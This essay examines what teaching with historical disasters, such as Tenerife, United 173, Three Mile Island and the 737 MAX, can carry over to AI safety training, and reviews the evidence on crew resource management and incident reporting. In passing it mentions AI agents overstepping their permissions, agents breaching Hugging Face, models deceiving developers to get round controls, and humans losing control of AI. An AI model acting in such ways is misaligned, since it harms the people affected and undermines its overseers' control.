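# Teaching AI safety and security with historical disasters: what carries over from aviation, nuclear, chemical and software accidents

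## How disasters become teaching cases, and what counts as transfer

Case-based teaching in safety means teaching a general lesson through a detailed account of one or more real accidents. Engineering schools, airlines, chemical companies and nuclear plants have taught this way for decades, and a few disasters come up repeatedly: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s. People who work on artificial intelligence now use the same cases. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use Challenger, the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that AI developers have yet to learn the lessons those accidents should have taught everyone. Whether these cases work for teaching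 AI safety depends on what engineers later do differently in their jobs, which is much harder to find out than whether they liked the course.

### From accident to lesson plan

After a serious accident, an official body usually investigates and publishes a report. *System Safety Literacy and Multidisciplinary Engineering Education* (Pendley and Saleh, 2011) describes how investigators try to understand why the accident happened and recommend changes that would prevent another. Few teachers give the full report to a class. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a teaching library of 121 aviation accidents, sorted by type of threat and accompanied by discussion questions. In Saleh's course at Georgia Tech, students could consult the official reports, but they discussed the Therac-25 from a journal article and Challenger from a BBC documentary. Students therefore mostly learn about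 an accident through someone else's later interpretation, which has already partly selected the lesson.

Sanchez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Integrating Accident Lessons into Foundational Aviation Education*, a 2026 conference paper, used the FAA library to build a lesson plan for an introductory aviation course at Bowling Green State University. They picked ten accidents, one a week, and matched each to the week's technical topic. Week four covers aircraft systems through the case of a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter that lost its gearbox oil. The pilots assumed the oil gauge was faulty. The gearbox should have run for 30 minutes without oil, but it failed after 11. The instructor asks why people might take such a warning for a false alarm, why it is risky to push a limit, and whether "land immediately" means to a pilot finishing the flight or landing in the nearest field. The discussion takes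 15 to 20 minutes.

The instructor thought students joined in more than the previous semester's class had, and noticed them bringing up old cases in later lessons. This is encouraging but weak evidence because, as Sanchez and colleagues point out, it is one teacher's impression of one semester, without a before-and-after test or a comparison group.

Accident stories are also used to teach people other than student pilots. Bartnicka, Kabiesz and colleagues (2021), who study workplace training in Polish factories, list stories about incidents among the common methods of teaching safety to employees in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Employers and H&S Services*. In AviationPros' *How to Tell the Human Factors Story Using Accidents and Events*, a trainer who has told such stories to aircraft maintenance crews for nearly forty years finds that accidents from before 1980, such as the Hindenburg,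 lack relevance for today's learners, while a double engine failure on a Boeing 777 feels more relevant. Software engineers may well find a helicopter gearbox just as remote as mechanics find an airship. Managers make many of the decisions that lead up to a disaster, and Pendley and Saleh want to reach future managers while they are still students.

### The case for teaching accidents to every engineer

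Pendley and Saleh think that all engineering students, whatever their department, should learn how accidents happen. (The later journal version is Saleh and Pendley (2012), *From learning from accidents to teaching about accident causation and prevention*.) One of their reasons is that graduates who know past cases protect their profession from what they call "technical amnesia". For example, after the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed in 1940, wind-driven flutter became a standard topic in courses on suspension bridges. Building codes also preserve these lessons, but an engineer who knows the history can argue for a precaution that no law yet requires.

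They also expect accident cases to make engineers better at talking to people outside their speciality, since disasters tend to have causes in design, maintenance, management and regulation at once. Students who see this may become less likely to assume that someone else is dealing with a risk. They also hope that designers who have studied failures will make a habit of imagining how a new machine could fail while they are still designing it. Cases may also affect students emotionally in ways that teachers can't plan.

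The argument from memory is probably weakest for AI, because an engineer who remembers flutter has learned about bridges rather than AI systems. Most of the value would have to come from the habit of imagining failure, which is the hardest of these benefits to test.

The Georgia Tech course opens with six cases, among them Challenger, Three Mile Island, the Therac-25 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. A student starts each discussion, and the class works through how the accident unfolded, what caused it, what only contributed, and what could have prevented it. The class then moves on to safety barriers and the mathematics of risk. In anonymous surveys students called the cases "eye openers", though several complained that Chernobyl was missing. Pendley and Saleh said the course was too new to assess its long-term effect. It was still running eight years later, according to Georgia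 Tech's *Prof. Saleh's Safety & Accident Causation class to present results* (2019), and an injury prevention centre at Emory University had added it to a certificate programme. This suggests demand for the course but doesn't show that it reduced accidents.

### Hazard, accident, precursor, system accident

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work much of this field builds on, gives the example of a runaway reaction in a chemical plant (Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*). An accident is the event in which the harm occurs. Older definitions tie accidents to energy. The US Department of Energy's investigation guide, which Pendley and Saleh quote, describes an unwanted transfer of energy that injures people, damages property or reduces output. This definition works for explosions, but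 it doesn't fit the theft of a database well. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson warned that lost or incorrect information can also cause unacceptable losses. For AI, it makes more sense to define an accident by the loss than by a transfer of energy.

A precursor event has the same causes as a later accident but does less harm. For example, a similar leak occurred at Bhopal the year before the disaster.

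The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "system accident" for an accident caused by interactions between parts, even if no part has failed. Leveson's examples are the Ariane 5 rocket, which Europe lost on its first flight, and NASA's Mars Polar Lander. In both, every component behaved as its designers had planned, but the combined behaviour caused the loss. Pendley and Saleh use the term more loosely, for accidents whose causes reach far back in time and involve many people besides the victims. The difference matters for software because a program can follow its specification exactly and still do harm.

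### Three explanations of one crash

In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The crew had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart gave Rozo's identifier as R, and the pilot typed R into the flight computer. In the computer, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

Although nobody disputes these events, Leveson (2004) finds seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong keystroke and the wrong turn, each of them logically sufficient. For instance, the captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot, the computer did not indicate that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and no international standard covered navigation databases. The Cali accident can therefore be a lesson for pilots or for regulators, depending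 on whether the teacher picks the missing check or the missing standard.

The simplest way to explain an accident is as a chain of events in which removing any one event would have prevented the loss. This works well for accidents involving broken parts and fairly simple machines. But the facts don't determine where the chain begins, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can trace it back to a suitable person and stop there. If the chain for the Cali air crash stopped at the pilots, students would learn to type carefully and ask a colleague to check.

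The psychologist James Reason wanted to get away from blame. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts a "person approach", which looks for forgetful or inattentive individuals, with a "system approach". His Swiss cheese model treats each safeguard as a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its example. Its slices include a convention for marking sides on scans, the surgeon's signature on the patient's skin, and a final check of the records in the operating room. At Cali, the slices would be the second pilot's check, the chart, the computer's display and the airline's training. The natural lesson is to fix the gaps in existing safeguards and add new ones.

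Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a picture of the current situation and corrects that picture through feedback. Losses occur when the parts of the system together break a safety limit, such as a maximum pressure or a minimum height above the ground. On this reading of Cali, the letter R meant one beacon to the pilot and another in the computer's database, and no feedback exposed the mismatch in time. Neither the pilot's eyes nor the computer had malfunctioned, so the lesson is for the people who name beacons, draw charts and design displays.

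Safety researchers disagree about how much these three models differ. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, classes Swiss cheese with the dominoes as a linear chain model. Kroll and colleagues object that Swiss cheese assumes random failure. If each of four safeguards fails one time in ten, independently, all four fail together one time in ten thousand. But at Bhopal the same cost-cutting shut off the refrigeration, delayed maintenance and reduced the workforce. When a single pressure weakens every layer, the failures are no longer independent, so the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The objection is somewhat hard on Reason, who was trying to turn attention from individuals to the system around them. The Loss Prevention Bulletin of IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists STAMP alongside dominoes and Swiss cheese as a model that analysts choose in advance, and warns that "What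 You Look For Is What You Find".

### Near and far transfer

Transfer means using something learned in one situation in a different one. It is near if the two situations look alike and far if they share only their structure. A helicopter pilot who has studied the S-92 case and lands at once when the oil pressure drops has made a near transfer. An engineer monitoring an AI system makes a far transfer if she sees an odd alert, remembers the pilots and their gauge, and investigates before dismissing the alert as a bug. Disaster cases in AI courses depend almost entirely on far transfer.

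Far transfer can involve several kinds of distance. A lesson may have to apply in another industry, be remembered for ten years, or be used on a night shift with nobody there to prompt it. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, distinguish nine dimensions and conclude that a single figure for the strength of far transfer would mislead. Some psychologists doubt that far transfer happens much at all. Detterman (1993) argues that people rarely apply what they learn in one situation to another, and cites Hegel's view that nobody had ever applied a lesson from history.

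Transfer can also fail at different points. The review article *Transfer* explains to biology teachers that students may know the material but not notice that it applies, or notice but not manage to apply it. The engineer with the odd alert might never think of the helicopter, or she might think of it at once but not know which check would distinguish a real alarm from a glitch. More stories might help her notice the connection, but to act on it she needs practice with her own tools.

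### Kirkpatrick's four levels

The usual scale for judging training is Donald Kirkpatrick's, whose levels are reaction, learning, behaviour and results. For example, a company that runs AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks largely on their own, might send forty engineers on a one-day course about ignored warnings, with the S-92 as the main case.

At the level of reaction, 36 of the 40 say on a form that they liked the day. To measure learning, the company has them read logs from an unfamiliar system before and after the course and mark the warnings that deserve a closer look. Their average score rises from five out of ten to eight. To measure behaviour, the company checks its alert records six months later and finds that engineers now close 15% of alerts without looking into them, down from 40%. To measure results, it counts the times agents overstepped their permissions and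 finds twelve in the year before the course and seven in the year after.

With counts this small, chance alone could easily produce the drop from twelve to seven, and so could a new monitoring tool that arrived in the same year. A course that works could even raise the count, because engineers who stop dismissing alerts will find incidents that their colleagues used to miss, and the course would then look like a failure at the top level. It would help to compare the team with a similar one that had not yet taken the course, and to collect several years of data.

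Whether learning changes behaviour depends as much on the workplace as on the course. According to Bartnicka and colleagues, people change what they do only if they want to, know what to do and how, work in a favourable atmosphere, and get some reward for the change. An accident story can make people want to change and perhaps give them some of the knowledge, but the employer has to provide the rest.

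### What AI security training covers, and why it borrows

AI security training teaches the people who build, test, deploy or defend AI systems to prevent accidents, misuse and break-ins. The US government's catalogue of cybersecurity skills, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for AI security, which it describes as the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely. The previous version, available on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described it more bluntly as protecting AI from cyberattack, keeping it contained, and countering the threat where the AI or its users have malicious intent. Containment is already familiar to people from the chemical and nuclear industries.

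One reason to borrow cases from older fields is that they have more of them. The airliner accidents in the FAA's library run from 1953 to 2013, while AI agents have nothing like sixty years of investigated accidents. Another reason is that engineering disciplines teach their failures, and FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, describes people in AI safety as trying to make their field more like an engineering discipline.

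Leveson's 2026 paper sorts the causes of accidents into three levels: the physical events, the conditions that produced them (a bad valve design, an operator who missed something), and the systemic factors behind those conditions, such as complacency, production pressure or poor feedback from incidents. The physical events are usually unique to one accident, but the systemic factors recur across an organisation or a whole industry. If that is right, an AI course should spend little time on the physical events and most of it on systemic factors, such as why a crew might expect a gauge to be wrong.

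Kroll and colleagues take this further than many AI researchers would. In their view, good benchmark scores and much of the work on making models behave as intended are improvements to a component, which cannot by themselves make the surrounding system safe. They also object to treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Yet *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same accident theory to that concern. It uses Leveson's model to trace how humans could lose control of AI systems, with an intelligence agency's surveillance system as its worked example. A teacher can therefore use the old cases without first deciding which AI dangers deserve the most attention.

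### True, remembered, acted on

Discussions of disaster cases often conflate whether a lesson is true of AI, whether learners remember it, and whether they act on it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The rule that a critical system needs a backup is good advice for pumps. But when NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly, as Leveson recounted in 2004. An engineer could remember the rule, apply it faithfully, and make the software worse. Something similar may happen when a team uses one copy of an AI model to check another, since whatever misleads the first copy may mislead the second. Finding out requires evidence about how AI systems actually fail, which exams and surveys of engineers cannot provide.

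People can also remember a sound lesson without using it. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, assessments of the site's culture consistently found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors, so workers there could have got full marks in a course on speaking up and still kept quiet.

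## Tenerife, United 173 and the training of flight crews

Since the early 1980s, airlines have trained crews to communicate, share tasks and challenge one another's decisions. This training is called crew resource management (CRM), and researchers have published dozens of evaluations of how well it works. The FAA's accident library files two crashes from the late 1970s under CRM. In both, a junior crew member saw a problem and mentioned it, but the captain carried on.

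### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977 a bomb went off at Las Palmas airport on Gran Canaria, and many flights diverted to the neighbouring island of Tenerife, including two Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan American. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so the controllers had both 747s taxi down the runway. The KLM aircraft went first and turned round at the far end for take-off. The Pan American aircraft followed, its crew counting the exits, while low cloud hid both aircraft from the tower.

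The KLM captain was under pressure to leave. A few months earlier, the Netherlands had stopped captains from extending a crew's working hours at their own discretion, and a captain who exceeded the limit could be prosecuted. The FAA library's page on the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, classes this pressure as an unintended effect of a rule meant to keep crews rested.

On the cockpit recording, the co-pilot stopped the KLM captain once, pointing out that they had no clearance yet, and the captain told him to ask for it. The tower replied with the route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. The captain started his take-off run while the co-pilot was still reading the route back. The co-pilot finished with "We are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that they were in position. The controller told KLM to stand by. At the same moment, the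 Pan American crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two messages interfered with each other, so the KLM crew heard a whistle over both.

The next exchange was audible in the KLM cockpit. The tower asked Pan American to report when it had left the runway, and the Pan American crew said they would. The KLM flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots, asked whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Nobody objected again. About thirteen seconds later the two aircraft collided, and 583 people died.

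The official Spanish report, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), gives as the fundamental cause four things the captain did, the last of which was his answer to the engineer. The investigators thought that his prestige might have made it hard for the other two to imagine him making such a mistake. Yet their three recommendations deal with exact compliance with clearances, standard radio language, and keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. None concerns how a crew should talk to its captain, the lesson that made Tenerife a standard CRM case. That lesson appears on the FAA page, written decades later, which faults the engineer for not insisting. As with the Cali crash, the facts support several lessons.

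### Portland, 1978

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people on board, was approaching Portland, Oregon. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt an abnormal vibration and could not confirm that the wheels had locked. They circled at 5,000 feet while they looked into the problem and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, they had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and were burning about 220 pounds a minute, enough for roughly an hour.

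After 38 minutes the captain asked for a landing weight based on another fifteen minutes in the air. The flight engineer answered that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". They had about 5,000 pounds left, enough for about 22 minutes at the estimated rate of use, but nobody did this calculation aloud. The first engine stopped sixteen minutes later, and the captain asked "Why?" several times. The aircraft crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*.

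The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. A contributing factor was that the other two crew members either did not grasp how serious the situation was or did not convey this to him. The FAA adds that the captain had far more flying experience than either of them, which may have made them less willing to question him.

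The flight engineer at Tenerife asked a clear question, and the captain dismissed it. The engineer at Portland gave a warning so mild that a captain busy with the landing gear could take it as a comment. A course that only tells junior people to speak up would have helped less at Portland than one that taught them to say "we have 22 minutes of fuel". The aircraft's equipment may also have contributed. United had fitted new fuel gauges seven months earlier, and the display of total fuel changed only in steps of 1,000 pounds. The crew assumed that some fuel remained even when the tank gauges read close to zero.

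### What a CRM course contains

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) is the main source for the history of the training. NASA had been studying the causes of airline crashes and held a workshop in 1979. Researchers there traced most of the human error in the crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. Many of the airlines present committed to new training. KLM had already introduced a human factors course in the late 1970s, and United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981.

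The accidents made these courses urgent but contributed little to their early content. United adapted a seminar for corporate managers, in which participants diagnosed their own management style. Some airlines used a game called "Lost on the Moon", in which players rank supplies by their usefulness for survival. Some pilots called the training "charm school". Over the next fifteen years, the courses focused more on work in the cockpit, with modules on briefings, stress, automation and breaking a chain of errors, and several airlines wrote the desired behaviour into their checklists.

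By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues wanted to rebuild crew training around managing error. People will always make mistakes, so a crew needs ways to avoid them, catch the ones they are about to make, and limit the damage from the rest. Their example is a wrong waypoint entered in the flight computer, an error that contributed to the crash at Cali. A good briefing might prevent it, a second pilot's check should catch it before anyone executes the command, and someone who keeps monitoring the aircraft's position may still notice in time to turn away from a mountain.

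The US Navy's version covers seven skills, including assertiveness, decision making and situational awareness (knowing what is going on around the aircraft). Every naval aviator gets classroom teaching once a year, and an instructor assesses the same skills in a real or simulated flight.

Instructors use accident accounts mainly in the classroom, to illustrate how fatigue, overload or deference leads to mistakes. Crews practise in a simulator. In line-oriented flight training (LOFT), a crew flies a complete simulated trip and can try out the skills without risking their licences. US airlines that join the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary scheme dating from 1990, get more freedom to design their training and in exchange must give every crew both CRM and LOFT.

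An instructor might tell the story of United 173, then give each crew an exercise in which a landing gear light won't come on and they have an hour's fuel. In the debriefing, the instructor can ask who first worked out how many minutes of fuel remained, whom they told, and in what words, so that pilots learn whether they would have made the same mistakes. European regulators have published a list of observable behaviours, called NOTECHS, that instructors can use to decide what to look for.

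### Reactions and learning

*Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 28 evaluations of CRM training from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power, and found that participants' reactions were mostly positive.

The largest set of reactions to CRM comes from *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012), a study of US naval aviators. Between 2000 and 2008 the Navy collected 51,570 answers to a survey question about whether CRM was improving safety and performance in the respondent's squadron, and about 83% agreed. But about 85% of the answers to all the questions in the survey were equally favourable, so the figure may reflect how naval aviators fill in surveys as much as what they think of CRM. The change over time is more informative. Crews of fighters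 and other tactical jets were less enthusiastic than the rest at the start of the decade but had largely caught up by 2003, after the Navy had adapted the course to their kind of flying.

Learning includes both knowledge and attitudes. O'Connor and colleagues gave 172 aviators a short, unannounced multiple-choice test, and the average score was 73%. Almost half got the question on situational awareness wrong, and the same share missed the one on decision making. The researchers also asked more than 500 aviators about their attitudes. Most strongly favoured open communication and junior people speaking up. But they tended to think that they themselves performed as well in an emergency as on a normal day, while recognising that other people did not.

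Neither test had a baseline or an untrained group, so the scores don't show whether the course taught aviators what they know and believe. Studies that include such comparisons are more favorable to CRM. In a 2008 meta-analysis, O'Connor and other colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found a large effect on attitudes and a medium one on knowledge. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation, and a large one about 0.8. If test scores follow a bell curve, a medium effect moves the average trainee from the 50th to about the 69th percentile of the untrained group.

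### Behaviour

The same meta-analysis found a large effect on behaviour, which researchers usually measure by having trained observers watch crews, often in a simulator. Five studies of naval aviators found more of the desired behaviour straight after training. Helmreich and colleagues point out that crews who coordinate well under assessment may not do so on normal flights. They prefer to have observers ride along on those flights and take notes that can't be used to revoke anyone's licence. Such observations have shown that training changes behaviour when it includes LOFT and regular refreshers.

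They also found that a significant share of the observed pilots neither checked each other's changes to the flight computer nor flew by hand when there was too much going on to reprogram it, although airlines had taught them to do both. A small group of pilots at every airline also rejects CRM altogether. Their colleagues and managers know who they are, and remedial training hasn't helped much. If some of them are captains, the course is failing with the pilots it is most important to reach.

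Salas and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion than the meta-analysis, calling the results for both learning and behaviour mixed. The evidence is weaker still outside aviation. Havinga, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?*, looked for evaluations in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. Only six met their fairly basic criteria of a comparison of some kind, a statistical test and a sound questionnaire. Two were positive, one was mixed and three found no effect. In all six, the researchers measured the effects right after the training.

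One of the two positive results came from a simulator study of nuclear plant operators. A team with CRM training worked together better than a team without it, but the trained operators were also more experienced, and the people who rated them had designed the course.

Havinga and colleagues also found that industries disagree about what CRM is for. Of 42 papers, ten linked it to following procedures more closely, and nine said it was not about procedures. This is a warning for AI companies considering their own CRM course, because two courses with the same name may be designed to change different things.

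### Why accident counts settle so little

The top level of Kirkpatrick's model is results, which here means fewer crashes. O'Connor and colleagues examined 238 mishaps involving the Navy's helicopters and tactical jets between 1997 and 2007, each of which destroyed the aircraft, cost more than a million dollars, or killed or permanently disabled someone. They simulated those eleven years 10,000 times, assuming that the underlying risk never changed. The real yearly counts varied no more than the simulated ones, so the researchers found no sign that the mishap rate had changed.

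The test can't show that CRM failed. The Navy introduced the training in the late 1980s and gives it to every aviator from flight school onwards. The curriculum had its last systematic update in 1999. A programme that prevented a third of all mishaps every year would produce a flat line over this period, and so would one that prevented none. The researchers knew they lacked a control group, and thought it would be unethical to withhold the training to create one.

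They also report that 69% of the mishaps involved a failure of crew coordination, up from 56% in an earlier study of mishaps from 1990 to 1996. The increase could mean that the training wasn't working, but the share would also rise if engines became more reliable while crews stayed the same, or if investigators got better at spotting coordination failures.

The problem is worse for airlines because they crash so seldom. Suppose an airline has one fatal accident every ten years on average, and a new course halves the risk. The course then raises the airline's chance of a decade without a fatal accident from about 37% to about 61%. A decade without one is therefore only weak evidence that the course works, and a crash would be weak evidence that it doesn't, since the trained airline still has a 39% chance of at least one. Helmreich and colleagues concluded that accident rates could never validate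 CRM because accidents are too rare and courses too varied.

Comparing a company's safety record before and after CRM doesn't isolate the effect of CRM either. Havinga and colleagues describe a shipping company whose record improved greatly in the four years after it introduced CRM, but it also adopted three other safety measures in that period, and accidents were falling across the industry.

So CRM seems fairly likely to change how crews behave, at least for a while, and this plausibly prevents some accidents, though no one knows how many.

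### Fading, and the part that stories play

Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots at several organisations some years after their first course. Pilots had become less accepting of the basic ideas, even where they had taken refresher courses. The researchers could only speculate about why. Managers may not have backed the training, or the examiners who check pilots may not have reinforced it. Airlines had also widened the courses to include cabin crew and other staff, which may have made them too general.

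Another of their guesses, more relevant to teaching with disasters, is that crews had forgotten the purpose of CRM. When researchers asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it was training to help people work together better. That answer left out the reason for working together, which is to catch mistakes before they kill someone. An accident story like United 173 might protect against this by making the reason hard to forget.

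It is unknown whether stories do this, because these evaluations covered whole courses. A typical course combines accident accounts with lectures, simulator flights and debriefings, is repeated every year, and often comes with new checklists. To separate the effect of the stories from that of the simulator practice, an airline would have to give some crews only the stories and others only the simulator, with the rest of the course unchanged, and then observe both groups on ordinary flights a year later. Helmreich and colleagues suspected that examples of crews who caught an error in time would teach more than examples of crews who crashed, but they had no data for this. If they were right, it would be awkward for a field that teaches mainly with disasters.

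Even within the United States, a crew resource management (CRM) course bought from another airline had less impact than one written around the buyer's own culture and problems. Abroad, borrowed courses often did much worse, particularly in countries where contradicting a superior counts as disrespect. CRM will probably be even less effective when borrowed by a software team, unless someone rewrites it for the warnings engineers see and the people they would have to contradict.

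### What better crews could not fix

The Boeing 737 MAX, one of Kroll and colleagues' cases, shows a limit of crew training. A MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew were trying to counteract a system they had not been told about.

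The evening before the first crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail surfaces, and flew on to Jakarta. This is the kind of teamwork CRM tries to produce. But their entry in the maintenance log didn't mention switching off the motor, and neither the mechanics nor the next morning's crew learned what had worked.

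By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, as Boeing advised, but then could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at their speed. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

MCAS relied on a single sensor, a design flaw that a more assertive crew could not have fixed. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In Leveson's terms, the pilots had a wrong picture of the aircraft because its designers had withheld information about it. If a developer hasn't told the people supervising an AI agent what it can do, they are in a similar position and may not know what to ask, however well they communicate with one another.

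### Incident reports, from airlines to AI

The Lion Air log entry shows why airlines want to hear about problems on flights that ended well. Helmreich and colleagues describe a scheme at American Airlines, set up with the pilots' union and the FAA, that let pilots report their own errors in confidence and without fear of punishment. It received nearly 6,000 reports in two years, and the airline could then fix problems that had not yet hurt anyone. But the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many pilots did not report it.

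The national counterpart, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in 1976. The FAA pays for it but NASA runs it, so pilots report their mistakes to an agency that cannot fine them. NASA removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

AI rules have adopted aviation's practice of incident reporting, but they differ in who reports and what must be reported. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to submitting a first report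 within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

In both cases the company reports, whereas the aviation scheme relies on reports from the person who made or saw the mistake. An engineer who misconfigured a test at an AI company depends on her employer choosing to treat her as American Airlines treated its pilots. The Californian law partly addresses this. It requires large developers to give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and forbids punishing them for using it.

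The bigger difference is probably how an incident is defined. Most categories in the Californian law require that somebody has already suffered harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A pilot's near-miss report has no real equivalent, although aviation gets most of its material from near misses. The public AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but it can only list those that somebody outside the company has heard about.

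Independent investigation has carried over less well than reporting. The NTSB does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising itself. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from it. Neither the Californian law nor the European code creates a similar body for AI. Outside researchers published reports after AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in 2026, but they had none of the NTSB's legal powers to demand evidence.

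## Three Mile Island and the exchange of experience between nuclear plants

About half of a reactor's core melted in the accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a crew at another plant had faced the same confusing instrument readings and made the same mistake. Nuclear plants had to report faults to their regulator, but nobody was responsible for making sure that operators at other plants learned from the reports, and this gap contributed to the accident. American pilots, by comparison, have been able to report near misses to a national system since 1976.

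### A stuck valve and a misleading light

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady by holding a cushion of steam above the water. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

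At 36 seconds past four in the morning, with the reactor at 97% power, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Two seconds later the turbine shut down, according to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Pressure in the reactor rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it. The reactor still needed that water because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown.

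The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, worked out why the crew didn't realize the valve was still open. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They could have recognized their mistake from the temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to a high reading there.

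Emergency pumps came on automatically and pushed in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor was short of water, but no gauge measured the level in the core. The operators were watching the level in the pressurizer, which was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up towards the open valve. They had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes they began cutting the flow, eventually to less than 100 gallons a minute.

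The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. The leak went on for over two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

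Very little radioactive iodine escaped, roughly one part in 500,000 of what stayed inside the reactor's cooling system. The Commission estimated the total cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired. It also thought that at most a few tons of fuel had melted. Engineers learned how much had melted only when they got cameras into the reactor years later, so a class that relies on the 1979 report alone will get the amount wrong.

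### The warning from Davis-Besse

The earlier event took place on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, where Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor. According to the editor's note to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the event started almost exactly like the later accident. The feedwater stopped, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed.

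This event was an unusually clear precursor, and several people recognised it as one. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to give operators clearer instructions. Colleagues worried that operators who followed his advice would overfill the system, and they asked another department to settle the question, which was still unresolved in March 1979.

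Two other warnings also failed to reach the plants. In January 1978 an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to misread an event of this kind. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the problem of a rising level with falling pressure and sent his work to the manufacturer, the NRC and its advisory committee. The Commission found that none of these organisations had passed the information on. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the manufacturer had neither told its customers nor covered the failures in its operator training.

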